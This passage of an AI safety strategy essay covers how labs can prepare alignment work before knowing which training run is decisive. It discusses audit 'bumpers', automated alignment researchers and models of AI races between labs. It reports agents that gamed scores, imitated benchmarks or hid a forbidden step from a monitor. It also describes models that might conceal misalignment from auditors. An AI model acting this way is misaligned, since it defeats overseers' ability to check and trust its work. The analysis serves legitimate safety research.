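Not knowing the deadline therefore wastes a limited share of the time, but it can increase risk by a much larger proportion. In the ten-run example, a decisive run has a risk of 5.7 per cent if it gets 25 staff-weeks of care, compared with 0.13 per cent if it gets 100. The comparison also assumes that a longer plan is never worse than a shorter one, but a safety team may not be able to tell whether its new plan is better than its old one.

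### Writing the plan before the emergency

Karnofsky applied the idea to AI in his *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. He suggests that a researcher imagine suddenly learning that someone could develop transformative AI within a few months using today's techniques, and then write down the practices they would actually use to make a misaligned system less likely.

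The plan would name a helpful task for the AI, such as a kind of safety research or advising people on strategy. Before fully training the AI, the developers would run small sandbox experiments based on current alignment research and keep trying things until they saw a behaviour they had specified beforehand. They would then train the AI more broadly while limiting what it could do. The researcher would also estimate the probability of catastrophe if developers followed the plan, ask other people why they disagreed, and revise the plan to answer their objections.

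Karnofsky intended the exercise to show how hard alignment is likely to be. If it is very hard, he would put more effort into persuading developers to cooperate and slow down. If it is easier, he would do more to help careful developers stay ahead. The exercise also produces a plan that a laboratory could use in an emergency. The plan's weak point is the behaviour that developers are supposed to wait for, since Karnofsky admits that he can't easily describe even an imaginary experimental result that would make him confident an AI system was safe.

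One alignment researcher presented a plan of this kind for a laboratory in Magma's position. It included using AI systems to help judge each other's work, giving a model fake opportunities to seize control, and training models to report security holes in code written by other copies of themselves. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent if laboratories followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He later regretted sounding relaxed about this and said the plan suited only dire circumstances. Preparing a plan in advance is still better than improvising one in an emergency.

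Google DeepMind adopted a similar aim for its research in 2025. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that developers will build very capable AI by 2030, so they want safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly if necessary. They concentrate on measures that fit how companies already train and run models. These include amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, and monitoring in stages, much like OpenAI's. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, even though it could bring greater benefits.

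This choice depends on future AI resembling today's. Shah and colleagues consider two ways this might be false. If progress with current methods stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the danger it was meant to prevent. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, the danger may remain and many of their safeguards may no longer be suitable.

### What makes work usable at short notice

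Anytime work can be slow to produce, provided little remains to be done when the decisive run appears. A secure operating system, for example, might take eighteen months to build and a day to install.

Someone must have written the method down in enough detail for a different team to repeat it. A technique that only one engineer knows is of little use if that engineer is busy or has left. The written version should also include the failures, because a team with two months to spare doesn't have time to rediscover them.

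Testing an alignment method on current models shows whether it works at all and what side effects it has. For example, a method that stops a model from deceiving users but also makes it refuse half their requests would be hard to adopt in a hurry. These tests can't prove that the method will work on a later model, but without them developers would have to find even its simple faults during an emergency.

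The method must also take little work to apply. Suppose that shared work in the ten-run example is half as effective as work designed for a particular run, and that a team needs two staff-weeks to adapt it to each run. Adapting it to all ten runs uses 20 staff-weeks and leaves 80 for the shared work, which reduces the risk to 2.7 per cent. If each adaptation takes five staff-weeks, the risk is 5.7 per cent. If each takes eight, the laboratory does no better than if it had divided its effort evenly among the runs.

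A method that can be used on a new model is more valuable than one tied to the details of an old one. Network controls on a sandbox don't depend on how the model inside it works. A detector that reads a model's internal activity may need retraining for each new model, since models may represent the same idea differently.

Other laboratories should also be able to use the work, even if they have different software, different chips and no access to the first laboratory's models. More laboratories will be able to use a method that needs only public tools and short instructions than one that relies on a company's private code.

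### When shared work beats separate work

The value of anytime work follows from the ten-run example. Suppose a laboratory has C staff-weeks and N runs that are equally likely to come first. If it divides the effort evenly, each run gets C/N staff-weeks of care. If it puts everything into shared work, every run benefits from all C, but each shared staff-week may do less good than one designed for that run. Let e be its relative effectiveness, so that e = 0.5 means half as much good. The shared work then gives every run the equivalent of eC staff-weeks, which is more than the even split gives if

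eC > C/N, or e > 1/N.

With ten runs, shared work is the better choice once it is more than a tenth as effective as work for a single run. This is true for any risk curve on which more care means less risk. The table shows the remaining risk on the exponential curve used earlier, where an even split leaves 12.1 per cent.

| Effectiveness of a shared staff-week | Risk after 100 shared staff-weeks |
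|---|---|
| 5% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0.13% |

Shared work also reduces the harm from not knowing which run will be decisive. Not knowing multiplies the risk by about ninety when effort is split evenly, but only by about twelve with half-effective shared work.

The threshold is higher when some runs are more likely than others to be decisive, because a laboratory can then direct more of its run-specific work at the most likely one. If three runs have chances of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the best split of 60 staff-weeks leaves a risk of 5.3 per cent. Shared work has to be about 44 per cent as effective as run-specific work to match this, compared with a third when the runs are equally likely. If the laboratory knew for certain which run would be decisive, shared work would have to be just as effective as run-specific work.

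Shared work may also go out of date. Suppose it is fully effective on the first run but loses 30 per cent of its remaining effectiveness with each successive run, so that 100 staff-weeks of it are worth 100 × 0.7^(k−1) on run k. The risk is then 0.13 per cent if the first run is decisive, 6.0 per cent if the fifth is, and 16.3 per cent if the tenth is. The average is about 7.6 per cent, still well below the 12.1 per cent of the even split, but the even split is safer if the decisive run is one of the last three.

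Upkeep can recover some of the loss. If the laboratory does half of the shared work before the first run and the other half before the sixth, the average risk falls to 5.6 per cent. The best timing also depends on when transformative AI is likely to arrive.

Nobody has measured how fast real safety work goes out of date, but the rate probably varies a lot. Anthropic's classifier for high-risk training environments needed a newer version within weeks, while a repair to a sandbox may last much longer.

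### Bumpers as a worked plan

In April 2025, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a plan that consists largely of work a laboratory can prepare before it knows which training run will matter. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would accept that their attempts to align a model may fail, and would set up enough safeguards to catch a misaligned model and correct it.

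The plan is meant for early artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, using human preferences, feedback from other models and rewards for good results.

Developers audit the model at several points, using many methods in parallel, and these audits are the main safeguards, or "bumpers". Some auditors look inside the model for signs of hidden aims. Others try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt the model in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.

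If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers look for its likely cause, perhaps by reading the training logs, testing earlier checkpoints or running a small experiment. In an easy case, they may find that one task rewarded the wrong behaviour. They then return to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview.

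The developers repeat this until the audits find nothing more. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change the plan and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach. Once a model passes, they begin to use it inside and outside the company but keep monitoring it. If they see a serious warning at this stage, they go back to look for a cause.

The plan rests on Bowman's hypothesis that developers are fairly likely to stop seeing warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that if they do, the resulting model is very likely to be aligned in the sense that matters. He is not certain of either part. He also assumes that researchers are unlikely to learn in time how to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will work, and he accepts that the plan largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety.

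No single bumper is reliable enough, so he wants about half a dozen, each built to the standard of a serious production effort. If six methods each catch 40 per cent of misaligned models and make their errors independently, together they catch about 95 per cent. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 4.5 per cent of the models that pass all six methods are misaligned. If the methods share a blind spot that covers a tenth of misaligned models, that share rises to about 12 per cent.

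The number of failed attempts is also evidence about whether a model that passes is aligned. Suppose that nine attempts in ten produce a misaligned model instead of one in two. The six independent methods still catch 95 per cent of the misaligned models, but about 30 per cent of the models that pass are now misaligned, because so few of the models tested are aligned. The developers would need about seven attempts on average to get a model that passes, rather than two. A laboratory whose model passes only on the seventh attempt should therefore trust the result less than one whose model passes on the first, unless it has good reason to think that it fixed the cause of the failures between attempts.

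Repeated attempts to train a model that passes the audits can also weaken them. Each time developers change the training to remove a warning sign, they may remove the misalignment or merely teach the model not to show it. Bowman thinks that with excellent versions of all his proposed methods, a laboratory might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes the audits. He suggests holding back some new methods until late in the process.

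Warning signs can be ambiguous too. A bad answer might be a mistake or part of a deliberate pattern, and experts will have to judge which. The plan could also be very slow and expensive if each correction requires discarding a large part of a long training run. It would then work only if competitors and regulators gave the developer enough time.

Bowman proposes testing the bumpers by having researchers who know every method deliberately build a misaligned model that is as likely as possible to pass. If they succeed, the bumpers need improvement. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try just a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

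Most of this plan can be ready before the decisive run. A laboratory can build the audits, practise on today's models and share what it learns. Finding the cause of a particular warning and retraining the model have to wait for the run itself, and the laboratory may not have enough time for them.

### Automated alignment researchers

That shortage of time is one reason to ask whether AI systems could do the repair work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce safety failures, with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

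A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). The agents worked on small models with public weights.

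For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Each would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read and build on each other's results.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, using a geometric average over three to five public benchmarks. A method that left any one benchmark unimproved therefore scored zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitor read their code before each run.

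Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model in adversarial situations. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a laboratory using such a system needs several good tests for each failure.

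Twenty-eight researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. Comparing the agents' best method with the average human proposal overstates the difference, since it was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

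The agents also worked on a model closer to those that companies release. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

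This result is promising, but it is not a fair comparison between 60 hours of automated work and Anthropic's whole process, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap if the decisive run consists of that kind of training.

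A later review found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. None of these became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write out such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

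The main benefit for a laboratory that can't predict its decisive run is that the laboratory could produce a new fix for each model instead of reusing an old one. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the models. The laboratory would keep the benchmarks, the evaluator and the instructions ready, and the agents would find the method. Anthropic has released the software for others to use. If this worked on the most capable models, safety work would lose less of its value from one run to the next. But the benchmarks go out of date, because tests that challenge today's models become too easy for later ones.

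### When quick methods stop working

Methods that work on current models may fail on much stronger ones. Bowman expects both parts of his hypothesis to become doubtful once systems reason much better than people. Existing training methods might then no longer produce an aligned model, and a model that understood AI safety better than its auditors might get past the bumpers in ways that no person had tested. Shah and colleagues likewise leave superintelligence to later research.

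The automated experiment has a similar limit. Agents can work on deception because researchers already have ways to score it, but agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is new, rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, which would make each attempt at a fix slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

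Anytime work can be worthwhile even if it has a considerable chance of failing. In the ten-run example, suppose that the half-effective shared work might do nothing for the decisive run. As long as the chance of this were below about 57 per cent, the shared work would still leave less risk than an even split of run-specific work, even if the run-specific work never failed. Run-specific work would probably fail in many of the same cases, because much of it would use the same techniques.

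Choosing between quick methods and slower theory is harder. Quick methods produce results that researchers can publish and companies can use, so they may attract most of the money and people. When Karnofsky wrote his discussion, he thought a very small share of alignment research was both relevant to the hardest problems and easy for newcomers to join. If the field rewards whatever is easiest to measure, researchers could spend years improving benchmark scores without working on those problems.

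Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that quick methods do nothing for the decisive run. With 100 staff-weeks of half-effective shared work, the total risk is 7.1 per cent, and 6 points of that come from the case where quick methods fail. Moving 20 staff-weeks to theory raises the risk from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent if quick methods work. Suppose also that the theory halves the risk if quick methods fail, provided it is ready in time. The move then reduces total risk if the theory has more than about a 25 per cent chance of being ready.

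Many theoretical projects would not be ready in time if people had to finish them. Some may need decades of human effort, and transformative AI could arrive in a few years.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long-term research can be valuable even if people don't finish it. AI systems that can do research may appear before the most dangerous systems, and could take over projects that humans have begun. People can direct those systems better if they already understand a line of research, even one far from practical use. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies especially to subjects such as decision theory and the mathematical study of agents, which have few immediate uses.

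The argument then depends on the chance of a successful handover, which requires four things. AI systems able to do the research must arrive before the danger does, someone must give them enough computing power to pursue the project, people must be able to trust or check what they produce, and the human work must have helped them get further than they would have without it. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24 per cent, just short of the 25 per cent in the example. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. The argument can therefore justify some theoretical work, but small doubts about each step quickly weaken it.

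Readers of the essay disagreed about who would control the computing power. One expected AI companies to devote most of it to their own projects, so a theory without their leaders' support would make no progress. Another replied that several companies compete to sell access to their best models, which outside researchers could use. A third thought companies might stop offering public access once models became dangerous enough. Anthropic's later decision to pause the general release of new frontier models makes that more plausible, though one company's pause does not end access to other companies' models.

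The August experiment gives some evidence about whether human work helps. Chen and colleagues started 30 sets of agents from a human researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But without a literature survey, the agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7 per cent of the gap, down from 29.4 per cent with one. They ran each condition only once, so the drop could partly be chance.

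The agents also followed the published literature closely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one known technique. This suggests that published work influences what AI researchers try, even if any one human suggestion adds little. That influence could also be a disadvantage, and one reader of the essay feared that if current theory is mistaken, AI researchers who start from it may entrench the mistake. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge rated as novel, the results in Petri were much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

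None of this tests the argument where it matters most, because the agents had benchmarks to measure their progress and a large literature to draw on. A project in the mathematical study of agents may have neither. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice their errors. A persuasive but false theory of alignment could be worse than no theory if a laboratory relied on it.

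People who want AI to continue their research could start by working out how to recognise a correct answer. They could state the problem precisely, record which approaches have failed and why, and identify results that a person or a simple program could check. They could leave work that is mostly engineering until AI makes it easy. If they expected to finish the project themselves, they would do the work in a different order.

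A plan to have AI finish alignment theory would depend on quicker methods succeeding. Shah and colleagues expect that if AI ever becomes superintelligent, earlier systems will have done much of the work of aligning it, but they point out that those earlier systems must be aligned too. Monitoring and access limits can stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best on research that people find hard to check. If a laboratory's quick methods fail to align its first AI researchers, it may have no AI it can trust to finish the theory.

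## Covering several labs when any of them may be first

A laboratory controls all of its own runs, even if it can't identify the decisive one. Funders, governments and independent researchers don't have that control, and they have less information when choosing among laboratories. The rule for dividing care among runs still applies. An outsider should weigh both each laboratory's chance of being first and how much extra help would reduce the risk there, though both are hard for an outsider to judge.

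### How open the race is

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

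These figures count models rather than companies, so some of the 17 changes may have been between two models from the same company. Still, an outsider can infer little from the latest ranking about who will lead in a year. Suppose that three companies are equally strong, and that every seven weeks there is an even chance that the lead passes to one of the other two. The current leader has a 50 per cent chance of leading after seven weeks, 38 per cent after fourteen, and almost exactly one in three after a year. A real company may have lasting advantages, such as more chips, but an outsider would need separate evidence of them.

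Open-weight and Chinese models are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in scores is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models followed seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

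A lag of this size makes a follower less likely to be first, but if a careful laboratory builds the first transformative system and the lag stays the same, less careful ones could have something similar within a year. An outsider who has helped only the leader will have done nothing directly to make those systems safer.

### Why the public leader may not be first

A small lead on the index may not be real. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, but the likely range for each spans more than ten points. The order can also change when Epoch recalculates its scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.7 points ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, in one edition of Epoch's table and 0.8 points behind it in another. Whether Google ever overtook OpenAI in February 2026 depends on the edition used.

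Which lab leads also depends on the skill being measured. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If transformative AI comes from automating AI research, the software engineering score may better predict which company will be first.

The index also gives little information about unreleased models. OpenAI had to decide how to control Astra weeks before any customer could use it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so its public scores may increasingly understate the capabilities of the models it has. A company can also use its models to speed up its own research in ways that no public benchmark measures. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently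 doubled about every month.

An outsider should therefore assign laboratories more even chances of being first than the rankings suggest, including some chance for a laboratory that is not near the top.

### What a race does to each laboratory's care

Laboratories are also uncertain about one another, which can change how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

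A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

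If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. These balance when

s = μ / (e·n).

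If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety:

s(x) = x / (e·n − e + 1).

Weak teams gamble because they would otherwise probably lose. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)·s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

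s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster, because any more safety would tempt the runner-up to overtake it.

The table applies these formulas to invented values.

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
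|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because teams can give up safety completely and any advantage, however small, wins the race. The comparisons are more useful. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it, though they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because it becomes very unlikely that all the teams are weak.

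Surprisingly, the model is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now know much more about their own progress, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public. The table shows that either can be safer. Public knowledge is worse when skill matters and enmity is high, because two close rivals know that they are close. It is better in the last row, where weak teams take large risks when they know only their own position.

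### When a small lead does not settle the race

Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model for two competing states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

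The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is then more likely to change the winner. They also find that public knowledge leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer below that.

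This is because close rivals respond quickly to luck. When they know they are level and the race is decisive, a small cut in safety greatly increases a side's chance of winning. As luck becomes more important, this advantage shrinks and both sides restore their safety. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because a weak one still doesn't know whether its rival is too far ahead to catch.

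Some history fits the model. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public knowledge would probably have reduced that race. Sputnik's launch in 1957 instead intensified competition by showing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases only illustrate the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues selected them and nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

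Decisiveness is just as hard to measure in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology extends an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a race to run known training methods on more chips is more dangerous than a race to find a new method. Publishing close rankings of unreleased models could also do harm in a race to scale up known methods.

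The loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own system carelessly. To model this, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Each state then gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' safety counts equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless both would otherwise have chosen full safety. A programme that covers only the likely winner would miss the risk from the loser.

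### How smooth chances reduce the pressure

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* traces the race to the bottom to the assumption that the better-placed team always wins. Under that assumption, when two teams are almost level, the one behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety, so the cut is always worth making. If the same cut changes the chance of winning only slightly, the team has to weigh a small gain against a small loss.

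Let f be a laboratory's chance of being first and s₁ the chance that its AI is safe if it is. Its rival's AI is safe with probability s₂. The laboratory values its own safe AI at a, its rival's at b, and an unsafe AI at 0. Its expected payoff is

f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂.

Moving effort from safety to speed increases this only if

(proportional fall in s₁) / (proportional rise in f) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁).

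The right-hand side is the share of value that the laboratory expects to lose if its rival wins. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50 per cent chance of being first and an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system. One of them could cut safety to 76 per cent, a fall of a twentieth, and raise its chance of winning to 55 per cent, a rise of a tenth. The left-hand side is then 0.5. If the laboratory thinks its rival's safe system would be 70 per cent as good as its own, the right-hand side is 0.3, and it should not make the cut. If it values the rival's safe system at only 20 per cent of its own, the right-hand side is 0.8, and it gains by making the cut.

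The laboratory's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to build a safe system, as well as on how much it would value that system. If it values the rival's safe system at 70 per cent but believes that the rival has only a 40 per cent chance of building one, the right-hand side rises to 0.65 and the cut is worthwhile again. Credible evidence that a competitor is careful can therefore make a laboratory more careful too.

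A careful laboratory far behind a reckless one is in a harder position. The essay's original calculation was wrong, and its author accepted a reader's correction. In the corrected version, the laboratory cares only that the winner's AI is safe. As it copies more of its rival's recklessness, its chance of winning rises linearly to 50 per cent and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. It should cut safety only while its chance of winning is below 25 per cent. For example, suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and its AI would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 30 per cent for the rival's. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 36 per cent. If the laboratory speeds up until it has a 25 per cent chance of winning, its own safety falls to about 68 per cent, but the overall chance of a safe outcome rises to 39 per cent.

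Companies still face commercial pressure even if their chances of being first change only gradually with their choices. One reader of the essay pictured the race as hundreds of rounds, where the company with the stronger product in each round gains more money and staff. A company can then have a reason to cut safety in every round, even if no single cut is likely to decide who is first.

### Four ways to cover several laboratories

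Four hypothetical laboratories take different levels of care. A has a 40 per cent chance of being first and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. B has a 30 per cent chance and the same risk. C has a 20 per cent chance and a 30 per cent risk, and D has a 10 per cent chance and a 60 per cent risk. The total risk of catastrophe is 4 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 19 per cent. The table uses invented effects to show what four responses might achieve.

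| Response | Effect in the example | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Back the likeliest leader | A's risk falls by half | 17% |
| Raise the minimum everywhere | C and D reduce their risk to 20 per cent | 13% |
| Share safety methods | Every laboratory's risk falls by a fifth | 15% |
| Combine the projects | One project is as careful as A | 10% |

Backing the leader works best when one lab has a long lead, wants help and can use it quickly. Two specialists inside such a lab may achieve more than ten outside it. But another lab may take the lead before the work is finished. In the example, helping A could also reduce the risk only slightly, because A is already careful. Nearly two-thirds of the total risk comes from C and D, which together have only a 30 per cent chance of being first.

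The best argument for a minimum standard is that care seems to vary widely between developers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) compares five large companies and estimates that the share of staff working on safety is under 5 per cent at the highest and under 1 per cent at the lowest. The companies' average marks from three outside assessments ranged from 17 to 51 per cent. The review also reports that Chinese companies often release their models' weights as soon as training ends. Staff numbers and marks are crude measures of danger, but they suggest that the least careful developers have a lot of room to improve.

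The developers that most need a minimum standard may refuse to follow it. If only C complies, the total risk in the example falls to 17 per cent instead of 13. If the standard slows A, B and C enough to raise D's chance of being first from 10 to 15 per cent, the total is 19.4 per cent, slightly higher than with no standard. A government can prevent this only if its rules apply to D.

Sharing safety methods avoids the need to guess who will be first. An auditing tool that one company publishes can protect any competitor that uses it. Companies can also share the work of testing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise and each published the results. Sharing is most useful for anytime work that does little to make models more capable.

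But a company with access to a method may not use it, and a company that feels safer may take more risks. If a shared method halves the danger of training at a given speed, a laboratory could train faster and end up almost as dangerous as before. How likely this is depends on the rivals. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A capable laggard with a bitter rival has more reason to gamble, and safer technology makes the gamble less dangerous.

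The leader could ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is the right size. If the lead changes every few weeks, AI laboratories may find it hard even to agree on which of them is ahead.

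Merging projects removes the race between them. The total risk is then the risk from the merged project, so in the example a merger helps only if that risk is below 19 per cent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether merging Western projects would be good or bad, but tentatively concludes that it would probably be bad.

The case for merging Western companies' AI projects is that the companies would have less reason to rush and could pool their chips. This could extend their lead over China, giving the combined project more time to slow down at a dangerous point. A government could also help protect the project from theft. But China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's results. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.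 Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish research to look responsible.

Forethought's main objection is the concentration of power. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to seize control of the state. The project's designers could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and limit its legal powers. But a government could reverse these policies more easily than it could remove real competitors.

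A merger also would not settle which training run will be decisive, because the combined project would still train many models and projects in other countries would continue. Shared methods and minimum standards are the safer choice for an outsider who can't confidently rank the laboratories, since their value depends less on predicting which one will be first. Backing one laboratory makes sense when help there would do several times as much good as elsewhere.

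### When the more careful firm should stand aside

In 2022, some readers of Karnofsky's Magma scenario proposed that laboratories deploy whichever system is best aligned. They gave an example in which one firm has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that is aligned in an ambitious sense, meaning that it shares human values and does not merely follow instructions, and a second firm has a 4 per cent chance. The first firm starts with better odds, but more than half the time it should prefer to let the second proceed, because the tests it runs after finishing its alignment work lead it to conclude that its own chance is now below 4 per cent.

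Suppose an aligned system passes the test 90 per cent of the time and a misaligned one passes 20 per cent of the time, and that 100 of every 1,000 systems are aligned. Then 90 of the aligned systems and 180 of the misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 33 per cent chance of being aligned. Of the 730 that fail, only 10 are aligned, or 1.4 per cent. The first firm will therefore prefer the second firm's system 73 per cent of the time. If it always acts on the result, the chance that the deployed system is aligned rises from 10 to about 12 per cent.

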